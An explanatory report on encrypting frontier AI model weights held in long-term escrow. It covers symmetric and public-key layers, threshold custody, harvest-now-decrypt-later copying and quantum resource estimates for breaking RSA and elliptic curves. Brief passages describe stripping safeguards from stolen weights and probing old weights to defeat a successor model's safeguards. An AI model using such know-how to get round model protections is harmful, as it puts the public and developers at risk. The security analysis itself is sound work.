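# Quantum and cryptanalytic threats to encrypted AI weights held in long-term escrow

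## What is an AI weight escrow, and what does its encryption depend on?

An AI weight escrow is an arrangement in which custodians hold a model's encrypted weights for release to named parties on agreed terms. The terms may set a release date or a triggering event, such as the supplier leaving a market. Escrow is an ordinary commercial device. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might make its commitments about AI credible, defines it as an independent third party holding assets for two or more contracting parties. Weights, unlike a deed or a sum of money, are a computer file, and anyone who can read the file can copy it. The custodians therefore keep them encrypted, and the encryption has to withstand every attack invented before the release date, including attacks by quantum computers that nobody has yet built.

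A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them or more. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats, singles them out for protection. Weights are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into a model, and whoever obtains them can in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. They can also run it on their own machines, without the developer's permission or any connection to the developer.

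### Why a customer would want weights in escrow

Most customers of the leading AI companies never hold any weights. They send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and they lose access when the service stops, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

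The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that a government could actually withdraw a model of this kind. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that it can do so by administrative order, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for the customer. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad worried more about an American "kill switch" than about the models' dangerous capabilities. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) had already listed service restrictions and the selective withholding of frontier capabilities among the ways a leading AI state could exploit states that depend on it.

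The usual advice to middle powers is to bargain, and Chatham House suggests they trade their specialised strengths for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. However, a company can honour such a guarantee only as far as its government allows. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no American promise of continued service could be fully credible. Escrow is an attempt to avoid this problem by having the beneficiary rely on the custodians and the encryption rather than on what the supplier will do in ten years' time.

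Woodward and Rogoyski do not propose escrow. They want dependent states to store weights locally, with enough computing capacity to run them, which is simpler when developers publish the weights. Escrow makes sense for a closed model whose developer will hand over the weights later, or under certain conditions, but not now. Even then, it has two limits that encryption cannot remove. First, a government that can cut off a service may also be able to forbid the deposit. The United States put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, and although it rescinded the rule that May, the underlying legal authority remains. Second, weights are useless without hardware. For Kimi K3, an openly released model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI recommends linked groups of sixty-four or more accelerator chips.

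### What has been proposed

A limited search of the literature in October 2026 found no multilateral proposal to escrow model weights for release on a set date as a guarantee of access, though one may exist. The closest proposal is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress. Under this proposal, nine founding states (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would build advanced AI together. If the technology permits, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, and decryption would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

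The purpose is to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself, so the plan is closer to a shared safe than to a promise of delivery. However, the encryption does not enforce the note's voting rules. Under those rules, releasing the weights requires two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, so the United States can block any release with its 52 per cent of the equity. The encryption depends only on how many countries take part, regardless of their equity. Six other founders could therefore decrypt the weights despite an American veto, although this would breach the treaty. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests a similar distribution of encrypted chunks but does not work out the details.

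A commercial precedent for ordinary software comes closer to the access guarantee. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and to give European partners the legal right to use that code if a court forced the company to suspend its services in Europe.

Other designs use similar cryptography for different purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt weights during training so that nobody, including the developer, can deploy the model elsewhere until an oversight body grants a key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design with no waiting period, in which a developer would place its model on tamper-resistant devices held by another state. That state could use the model privately and irrevocably, but could not copy it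 or remove its safeguards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that such devices could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with the agreed parties. This arrangement would be better for a beneficiary than escrow, provided that the devices can resist a state with years to take them apart.

### The layers, with a worked example

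A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, takes up about 2 TB, which fits on a single commercial hard drive. In a hypothetical escrow, the developer seals these weights in December 2026 for release at the end of 2036. Nine custodians in different countries share control, and any five of them together can release the weights.

The developer first encrypts the 2 TB of weights with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The output, called ciphertext, is a file of about the same size that looks like random noise to anyone without the key. The secrecy of the weights now depends on this key, called the data key. With AES, the standard symmetric cipher, the data key can be 256 bits (32 bytes) long.

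Cryptographers measure a scheme's resistance to attack in bits of security. A scheme has *b* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^*b* operations, so every extra bit doubles the work. At 128 bits, an attacker faces about 3.4 × 10^38 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second about eleven trillion years. Because the measure depends on the best known attack, finding a better one lowers the security of the scheme, including for ciphertexts made years earlier.

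The custodians must hold the data key in a form that none of them can use alone. Key wrapping means encrypting the data key under another key, and designers usually use public-key encryption for this. Each recipient has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key that the recipient uses to decrypt. The developer can therefore encrypt the data key for a custodian in another country without first sharing a secret with them. Public-key encryption is too slow for 2 TB of weights but fast enough for a 32-byte data key, which is the practical reason for using two layers of encryption.

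The public-key layer also depends on a different kind of assumption. An attacker can do little better against a good symmetric cipher than try keys. A public-key scheme relies on a particular mathematical problem being hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and attackers may be able to exploit the problem's structure. This is why an RSA key, whose security depends on factoring, needs about 3,072 bits to reach 128 bits of security. It is also why quantum computers threaten the two layers unequally. Shor's algorithm would solve the problems behind today's common public-key schemes outright, while Grover's would only speed up the search for a symmetric key.

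In a threshold scheme, any *t* of *n* parties can use or recover a key, but fewer than *t* cannot; here *t* is five and *n* is nine. In the classic construction, the key is the constant term of a random polynomial of degree four, and each custodian receives one point on the curve. Any five points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while four leave every possible key equally likely. The developer can then encrypt each custodian's share under that custodian's public key. Alternatively, the custodians can jointly hold shares of a single private key. The developer wraps the data key under the matching public key, and five custodians cooperate to unwrap it without ever assembling the private key in one place.

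Both arrangements guard against dishonest or careless custodians, but they don't help if the public-key encryption is broken, because an attacker with copies of the wrapped material can then recover the data key without any custodian's cooperation.

In the basic design, the release date is an instruction to the custodians, because the encryption itself cannot check the date. Any five custodians can ignore that instruction and open the weights in 2029. Time-lock encryption, which aims to make a message openable only after a set time, would enforce the date mathematically rather than by contract. If release depends on an event, such as the supplier withdrawing service, someone must decide whether the event has happened, and the parties are most likely to disagree about that when the escrow is needed.

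Commercial systems already release keys only under certain conditions, though over minutes rather than decades. In NVIDIA's documented design for running a company's model on a customer's premises, the model's owner ships encrypted weights and writes a release policy. The receiving machine must then present a signed report on the hardware and software it is running, called attestation evidence, and a separate key authority hands over the key only if the report matches the policy.

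Custodians act only on release orders that bear the required digital signatures, which let them tell real orders from forged ones. The signer uses a private key to compute a short tag on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the tag fits. The developer should also sign a fingerprint of the ciphertext at deposit, so that in 2036 the beneficiary can tell whether someone has swapped the file. That signature proves only that the file is the one the developer deposited, so an inspector has to check before the sealing that it holds the promised weights.

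### Two ways to fail

If the escrow opens too early, the developer loses the product of its investment. The damage may also spread well beyond the developer, because many of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. Nobody could recall the copies. The developer may not learn of the breach, since a thief who decrypts a copied file has good reason to keep quiet.

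The escrow may also never open. Custodians could lose their shares, cease to exist, or obey a government order to refuse, and the beneficiary might not find out until 2036, after relying on the escrow for ten years. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers escrow for AI resources such as chips, warns that whoever controls the escrow could destroy its contents, or that a state with powerful AI could steal them back. NVIDIA's list of what its system cannot prevent includes both leaks and loss of access. A compromised key-release administrator can release the weights, and the machine's operator can always switch it off or decline to start it.

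Measures that prevent early opening tend to increase the risk that the escrow can't be opened when it should be, and vice versa. A five-of-nine rule is a compromise, because it takes five custodians acting together to open the escrow early and five missing or unwilling ones to keep it shut. Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian has an independent one-in-ten chance of being out of action in 2036. The chance that five or more are out, leaving the weights locked, is then about 0.09 per cent. Under a six-of-nine rule like Forethought's, six custodians would have to collude to open the escrow early, but four absences would be enough to lock the weights, which raises the chance of a lockout to about 0.8 per cent.

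That arithmetic holds only if custodians fail independently. Bribes, fires and bankruptcies mostly affect one custodian at a time, but all nine custodians use the same encryption and signature scheme, so a mathematical break would expose every share on the same day.

| Layer | What it assumes | What failure causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted under the data key | The data key is random, and no attack on the cipher is much faster than trying keys; at least one intact copy of the ciphertext survives | A broken cipher opens the weights early with no custodian involved; loss of every copy means they never open |
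| Data key wrapped with public-key encryption | The mathematical problem behind the scheme stays hard for the whole term; custodians keep their private keys | A solved problem opens the weights early, whatever the custodians do; too many lost private keys mean they never open |
| Key split five-of-nine | Fewer than five custodians collude or leak; at least five remain able and willing to act | Five leaks or colluders open the weights early; five absences or refusals mean they never open |
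| Release condition | Custodians, or a time-lock mechanism, apply the date correctly | A date applied too soon opens the weights early; a dispute or a dead mechanism means they never open |
| Signatures on the release order | Nobody can forge a signature; the authorised signers keep their signing keys | A forgery leads honest custodians to release early; lost signing keys leave no valid order to obey |

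## What does a copied ciphertext give an attacker, and how long must it stay closed?

An attacker who copies the escrow's ciphertext in 2026 cannot read it then, but can store it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Nothing the custodians do to their own files in the meantime changes the attacker's copy. How much this threatens a weight escrow depends on how soon the encryption can be broken and how long the weights remain worth reading.

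### From copied files to working weights

In the worked example, the attacker has to copy both the 2 TB of encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. An attacker who copied only the weights would have to guess the 256-bit data key.

The wrapped key is small. If the developer splits the data key into nine shares and encrypts each one to a custodian with 3,072-bit RSA, each wrapped share takes up 384 bytes and all nine take up about 3.5 kilobytes. The attacker needs any five of them. If the custodians instead hold shares of a single private key, there is only one wrapped data key to copy. The attacker also needs the matching public keys, which nobody tries to hide.

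The encrypted weights will exist in several places. The developer has them before the deposit, they probably cross a network to reach the custodians, and each custodian then keeps a copy and perhaps a backup. Copying 2 TB takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Someone recording the network link would usually capture the file inside another layer of encryption that protects the link, but if that layer relies on the same kind of public-key scheme as the key wrapping, a machine that breaks one can break the other. The wrapped key may turn up in all the same places, and also in e-mail or the encrypted file's header, because people who trust the wrapping have little reason to guard the wrapped key.

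If each custodian holds the full package, meaning the encrypted weights and all nine wrapped shares, a government that controls one custodian doesn't need to steal a copy. Once it can break the public-key scheme, it can bypass the five-of-nine rule by unwrapping the shares itself.

Storage costs would not stop an attacker from keeping a copied ciphertext. At an assumed $1 per terabyte per month, typical of the cheapest cloud archives, storing 2 TB for ten years costs $240, or $2,400 at ten times that price. Files of this size already circulate widely. The published weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and most people who hold them lack the hardware to run them.

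An attacker with a large enough quantum computer can use Shor's algorithm to compute a custodian's private key from the public key, then unwrap that custodian's share. Repeating this for four more custodians gives the attacker enough shares to reconstruct the polynomial and recover the data key. If the custodians share one private key, the attacker needs to break only that key. Decrypting the weights with the data key is then ordinary AES decryption, which takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The custodians can't detect any of this because the attacker never contacts them.

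### Is anyone actually harvesting?

Official statements on this point have become firmer over the past six months. In June 2026 the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order on post-quantum encryption, described a "risk" that adversaries would collect American information now and decrypt it later. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, also titled *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, said foreign actors "may already be collecting" such data. By 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) had said in a release, quoted in CBS News's *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, that "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available."

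The public evidence has not grown stronger in the same way. Neither CBS News nor Singh, in *Post-quantum cryptography*, reports any incident, culprit or quantity of data behind the NSA's statement, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* treats it as a claim. The NSA may well know of cases that it cannot publish, but it also wants the operators of sensitive systems to hurry, so its assertion alone is limited evidence. Some time after Congress passed a quantum-preparedness law in December 2022, Tech Monitor asked about the matter directly and found many analysts and cryptographers willing to attest to the threat but few willing to go further.

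The Venona project is good evidence that a state will keep unreadable messages for decades if it thinks they matter, though it is not evidence of who is collecting what today. American codebreakers began work on intercepted Soviet telegrams in 1943, and the project closed only in 1980. They succeeded because the Soviet side had reused keys meant for a single use, not because of a new kind of machine.

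It is prudent to assume that somebody has had a copy of the ciphertext since the day of deposit, whether or not anyone is recording encrypted traffic in bulk. The escrow is a much easier target than the internet at large because it sits in a few known places, under a contract that describes the contents and gives the release date. An attacker needs only one copy, and copying leaves the original intact, so the absence of reported theft is weak reassurance.

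### Mosca's inequality

The usual test for whether an organisation has left its move to post-quantum encryption too late comes from Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*. Let *x* be the number of years for which the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the organisation needs to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until a machine exists that can break the old encryption. The organisation has a problem if

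*x* + *y* > *z*.

An organisation that encrypts new records every day will keep using the old scheme until its migration ends, *y* years from now. The last record encrypted under that scheme must then stay secret for another *x* years. If a quantum computer that can break the old scheme arrives within those *x* + *y* years, an attacker who has been collecting the records can read some of them while they are still sensitive.

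Government deadlines suggest how large *y* can be. In the June order, the White House told agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment, which includes key wrapping, by the end of 2030. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urges large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035. Counting from December 2026, *y* is about four years under the American deadline and up to nine under the British one. If an organisation takes all the time allowed and its records must stay secret for ten years, they are safe only if no capable machine appears before the end of 2040 under the American deadline, or 2045 under the British one.

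A weight escrow is different because the developer makes its ciphertext on a single day. Suppose the developer wraps the data key with RSA in December 2026 and an attacker copies the package that evening. The custodians might move to post-quantum wrapping in 2028, or in 2035, or the next morning, and the attacker's copy would still have the RSA wrapping. Migration time therefore drops out, and the copy is in danger if

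*x* > *z*.

This test removes the only term that the escrow's operators could have influenced, although its ten years is less than fourteen or nineteen. An organisation with a continuing flow of records can spend money to shorten *y*. Once an attacker has the escrow copy, the contract fixes *x*, and *z* depends on progress in physics and mathematics. The developer has to choose before sealing whether to wait for a post-quantum wrapping, which would delay the escrow but leave no RSA-wrapped copy behind.

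### The example at three dates

The table applies this to the escrow sealed at the end of 2026 for release at the end of 2036, so *x* is ten years. The three dates are illustrative, and expert estimates of when a capable quantum computer will exist differ widely. The same arithmetic works for a mathematical breakthrough that needs no quantum computer.

| Attack becomes possible at the end of | Years after sealing (*z*) | Age of the model | Result for a copy taken in 2026 |
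|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 4 years | The weights open six years early |
| 2033 | 7 | 7 years | The weights open three years early |
| 2040 | 14 | 14 years | The scheduled release came first, by four years |

The last row assumes that secrecy stops mattering at the scheduled release. That is right for the escrow's own obligation, which is to keep the weights closed until 2036. But the weights are released only to named parties, and the contract may require the beneficiary to keep them confidential for longer. If it requires a further ten years, *x* is twenty and the 2040 attack matters too. If the supplier leaves the market in 2029 and the custodians hand over the weights early, the escrow's obligation to keep them closed ends then.

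### Would the weights still be worth money?

The table shows the ciphertext being opened six years early, but it doesn't measure how much damage that would do. AI models become outdated quickly, and a sceptic could reasonably argue that by 2030 anyone will be able to download a better one for free, in which case the $240 spent harvesting the escrow would be wasted.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined capability index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found a gap of 4.4 months by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka puts most of the leading open models two to six months behind at release, based on figures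 that run to December 2026 and appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

Government testers tend to find longer gaps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Benchmarks chosen by its Chinese developer suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's suite included non-public tests, which are harder to prepare for, so its figure is probably the safer one for this purpose. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for open models from most of 2025. Even with a ten-month lag, a model sealed in December 2026 would have an open equal by late 2027. An attacker who decrypted the copy at the end of 2030 would get the model about three years after an open one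 had matched it.

Prices fall quickly too. Using a model about as good as GPT-4 cost some $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to Mozilla figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The price fell fiftyfold, or by a factor of about 3.7 each year. If that rate held through 2030, which is uncertain, work that costs $100 at the end of 2026 would cost about 54 cents. Some comparisons show a faster drop. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. However, DeepSeek's model did much worse on long simulated attacks, so it was not an equivalent replacement.

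An old model is also inefficient. The thief would need enough hardware to run a trillion parameters, when a newer and smaller model might do the same work more cheaply. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, recorded that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. Without a business to deploy and support them, the weights are also worth less than the developer's sales suggest. Business Standard reports that 73 per cent of large enterprises have adopted closed models, against 57 per cent for open ones, and attributes the preference largely to the work of deploying and managing a model oneself. A thief would face the same work without the developer's support.

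The gap may not stay small until 2030. These figures come from a period when several companies, most of them Chinese, gave away models that had cost a great deal to train. On the measure Business Standard cites, the gap narrowed from eight percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3. The analyst firm RedMonk, whose findings appear in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, notes that Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, that Meta turned to a closed model after years of open ones, and that developers now take longer to publish weights after announcing a model. In July the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models.

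Still, a four-year-old model would not regain much of a market unless the gap grew to about five times its longest measured length. If only commercial value matters, the sceptic is mostly right, and *x* is probably closer to two years than to ten.

### How long do the weights stay dangerous?

A thief could strip the safeguards from stolen weights, but AISI points out that anyone can do the same to an open model. The escrowed copy therefore adds danger only if the thief could not download an equally capable open model.

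If open models keep pace, the added danger in 2030 will be small. They are less certain to keep pace in dangerous capabilities than in general ones. AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI put the figure at six to seven months in October. Both comparisons match an open model to a closed one it has already caught up with, so they do not show when open models will catch up with the newest closed ones. AISI warns that its results cannot predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3 performed well below the most recent closed models of this kind. A developer putting its best model into escrow in December 2026 would be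 depositing one of these newer models.

Policy could also maintain the gap between closed and open models. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". If governments or developers adopted this view, the most dangerous models would stay closed. A harvested copy of one could then remain rare and useful for many years, and stricter limits on open release would make it more valuable to an attacker.

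A stored model that can attack computer networks in 2026 will have the same skill in 2033, although its targets will have changed. AISI regards the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare. By 2033, defenders will have had seven years to do so and will have better AI models to help them. Some attacks depend less on the model's age. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A model doing this reads each new fix as it appears, so it can remain useful after its knowledge is out of date.

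Biological weapons may be a harder case than cyberattacks, because nobody can patch the human body as they patch a browser. But @IT reports the argument that building biological or nuclear weapons involves far higher practical barriers than attacking software. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and cautions against drawing inferences about others, so the open-model figures offer little guidance on how long the biological danger would last.

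Weights also contain information about how the developer works. A thief can read off the model's architecture and may be able to recover passages of its training data. The training recipe is harder to recover because the weights don't record the training process. Competitors will rediscover many of the technical ideas within a few years, but personal or confidential material that the model memorised can stay harmful for longer.

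The old weights may also help an attacker defeat the safeguards on the developer's newer models. Someone who holds a model can privately test millions of inputs on it, look inside it to see why some defeat its safeguards, and then try those inputs on its successor. This should work best when the two models share training data or safety methods, and less well with each generation between them, of which there could be many by 2030. This is a plausible reason for the developer to worry most about the first years, but the figures on open models and prices don't measure how quickly the attacker's advantage disappears.

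For security, then, *x* could range from under two years, if open models keep catching up in every dangerous field, to longer than the whole escrow, if they stop.

### What early opening does to the bargain

An escrow is also a deal between the supplier and the recipient. A middle power might offer investment, data or political support in 2026 because it expects to receive the weights in 2036, and the supplier might agree because it expects them to stay unreadable until then. For this deal, the required secrecy period *x* is ten years, regardless of the model's market price.

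The sceptic's argument is hard to use in defence of the escrow. If a 2026 model is worthless by 2033, it will still be worthless when the beneficiary receives it in 2036, and there was little point in promising it. Anyone who thinks the escrow is worth its cost must believe that an old model keeps some value, and a thief would get some of that value too.

AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that they give users a dependable base which providers cannot change or withdraw, and an escrow beneficiary would gain the same from holding the weights itself. When attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, it asked closed frontier models for help. Their guardrails blocked its requests, so it defended itself with a model from the GLM series, as @IT recounts. That week, a model Hugging Face could run as it liked was more useful than a better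 one it couldn't use for the task. The example only partly supports escrow, because GLM was free to download and an escrow is worth more than an open model only where the escrowed model can do something that open ones can't.

The guarantee may be most valuable as insurance. If the supplier withdrew its service in 2028 and that triggered the release, the beneficiary would receive a two-year-old model when it needed one. Such an escrow provides most of its value in the early years, so an attack in 2030 would do more harm than one in 2033.

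The harm also depends on who decrypts the copy. If an outsider does, the beneficiary can still collect its weights in 2036, but they will no longer be exclusive. If the beneficiary does, perhaps through a custodian on its own territory, the supplier can no longer withhold the weights, and the beneficiary has less reason to honor the agreement for its remaining years.

No one has published a price for a ten-year guarantee of this sort. The lag of open models is relevant to what the beneficiary will finally receive, and the suspension of Fable and Mythos in June showed that the risk of losing access is real, but a negotiator can't derive a price from either. The expectation of a quantum computer that can break the encryption can do damage long before one exists. A supplier that believes a copy could be decrypted in 2030 has to treat a ten-year escrow as a four-year one when it signs, and may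 decide to deposit a weaker model, or none.

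## Which parts of the escrow could a quantum computer break, and how soon?

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key wrapping with Shor's algorithm (1994), but Grover's algorithm (1996) would barely help against a 256-bit data key. No existing machine can run either algorithm at a useful size. When a harvested copy becomes readable therefore depends on how large a machine Shor's algorithm needs and how soon engineers can build it.

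### How Shor's algorithm finds a private key

An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Shor showed that *N* can be factored by finding the period of a certain sequence, which is the number of terms before it starts to repeat. The sequence consists of the remainders when *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on are divided by *N*, where *g* is a chosen number that has no common factor with *N*.

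For *N* = 15 and *g* = 7, successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again when divided by 15, so the period is 4. Because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each shares only one of its prime factors, 3 for 48 and 5 for 50. In general, if the period *r* is even, *N* divides (*g*^(*r*/2) − 1)(*g*^(*r*/2) + 1), and Euclid's method for finding common factors usually extracts a prime. When it doesn't, the attacker tries another *g*.

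For a 2,048-bit *N*, the period *r* can be hundreds of digits long, so an ordinary computer cannot list remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. It can put a register of qubits into a superposition of a vast number of exponents and compute the remainder for all of them in one pass. Reading the register then would give only a random exponent, so the machine first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which picks out repeating patterns. Contributions from exponents spaced *r* apart reinforce each other at multiples of the frequency 1/*r* and cancel almost everywhere else. A measurement then gives a number close to one of those multiples, from which a short ordinary calculation recovers *r*.

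Diffie-Hellman depends instead on the discrete logarithm problem. A custodian's private key is an exponent *x*, and the public key *h* is the remainder when *g*^*x* is divided by a large prime. The problem is to recover *x* from *h*. The attacker considers the function *g*^*a* × *h*^*b*, which equals *g*^(*a* + *xb*) modulo the same prime. Raising *b* by one and lowering *a* by *x* leaves the result unchanged, so finding the step at which the function repeats reveals *x*.

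The argument also applies to elliptic curves, where the same pattern appears even though the operation combines two points rather than multiplying two remainders. According to *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017), a large enough general-purpose quantum computer would completely break every system in use that is based on factoring or discrete logarithms. That includes the pairing-based schemes often used for time-locks.

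### What such a machine needs

A physical qubit is a single atom, ion or superconducting circuit, and today's good ones make roughly one error per thousand operations. According to figures in *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), breaking RSA-2048 takes about a billion of the most resource-intensive operations, with error rates below 10^−13. No one expects to build a physical qubit that good. Engineers instead spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check them for signs of error, without reading the information itself. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable.

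The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the error-correcting code. The best-understood code, the surface code, arranges qubits in a grid where each interacts only with its neighbours. It typically needs a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Newer codes, called quantum LDPC codes, need about ten and sometimes as few as two, but their qubits must interact over long distances. This is easier with atoms or ions, which can be moved around, than with circuits fixed to a chip.

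The most resource-intensive operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Shor's algorithm consists mostly of arithmetic, and adding numbers requires this kind of logic to carry digits. Error-corrected machines can perform many simpler gates with few extra resources, but each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared "magic states". The number of logical qubits therefore largely determines how big the machine must be, and the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long it must run.

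Longer RSA keys do little to slow a quantum attack. In the design from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), the number of Toffoli gates grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so moving from 2,048-bit keys to the 3,072-bit keys of the worked example multiplies it by about 3.4. The same change makes an attack by ordinary computers about 65,000 times harder, raising security from 112 to 128 bits. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that the number of logical qubits rises from 1,399 to 2,043. They found no published estimate of the physical qubits needed for the longer key.

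### How large a machine would break the wrapping?

In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking one RSA-2048 key would take 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced that to under a million qubits, but with a longer runtime of up to a week. Both estimates assume a flat grid of qubits with a 0.1 per cent error rate, one microsecond for each round of error checking, and ten microseconds for the control system to react to a measurement. Much of the reduction came from replacing arithmetic on 2,048-bit remainders with arithmetic on many small remainders, keeping only an approximation of the result. Gidney's 2025 design also stores idle logical qubits more densely and uses less of the machine to make magic states.

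Elliptic curves turned out to be easier to break than RSA. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), Google's Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two circuits for breaking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. With hardware assumptions like Gidney's, either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. At ten microseconds per Toffoli gate plus a 50 per cent overhead, the runs would take 23 and 18 minutes. A 256-bit curve and 3,072-bit RSA both offer 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, but the curve's much shorter keys give a quantum computer less arithmetic to do.

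Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they have them. The proof covers the main arithmetic step but does not show whether anyone can build the machine. The claim about the circuits now looks solid, because an independent researcher published a design with similar resource requirements in June. Żarski and colleagues also describe a public contest to improve the arithmetic step. By late July, the best entry had a resource score more than 50 per cent below the reference circuit's, although the resources for the two were counted somewhat differently.

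Also in March 2026, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimated how small the machine could be. Their design, from the start-up Oratomic and Caltech, holds individual atoms in beams of light and moves them around to run the newer codes. About 10,000 atoms would suffice, but Physics World reports that a machine of this size would take three years to break one 256-bit curve key and 120 years to break one RSA-2048 key. With 26,000 atoms, the curve key would take ten days, and with about 102,000 atoms, the RSA-2048 key would take 97 days. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits who did not work on the study, told Physics World that the small design mostly combines techniques that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the faster one relies on more speculative assumptions.

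In September, IonQ, which makes trapped-ion computers, gave a similar estimate for its own technology. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, designed a machine of 19,397 ions that would attack secp256k1. One attempt would take 25.7 days, with an estimated 63 per cent chance of success, or 41 per cent using the lower bound they proved on the algorithm's performance. An attacker would therefore need between 41 and 63 days on average, according to *IonQ Compiles Shor’s Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026), an independent analysis. Other curves would probably take longer, because the circuit exploits the special form of secp256k1's prime. In the open design from June, the version for general primes needs 84 million Toffoli gates, compared with 58 million for secp256k1.

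A quantum computer that can compute discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve can recover encryption keys as easily as signing keys, so it would threaten the confidentiality of an escrow that wrapped its data key with elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman. IonQ's *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* (2026) describes its result as a problem for authentication and not for confidentiality. That is right for Bitcoin, which uses the curve for signatures, but not for such an escrow.

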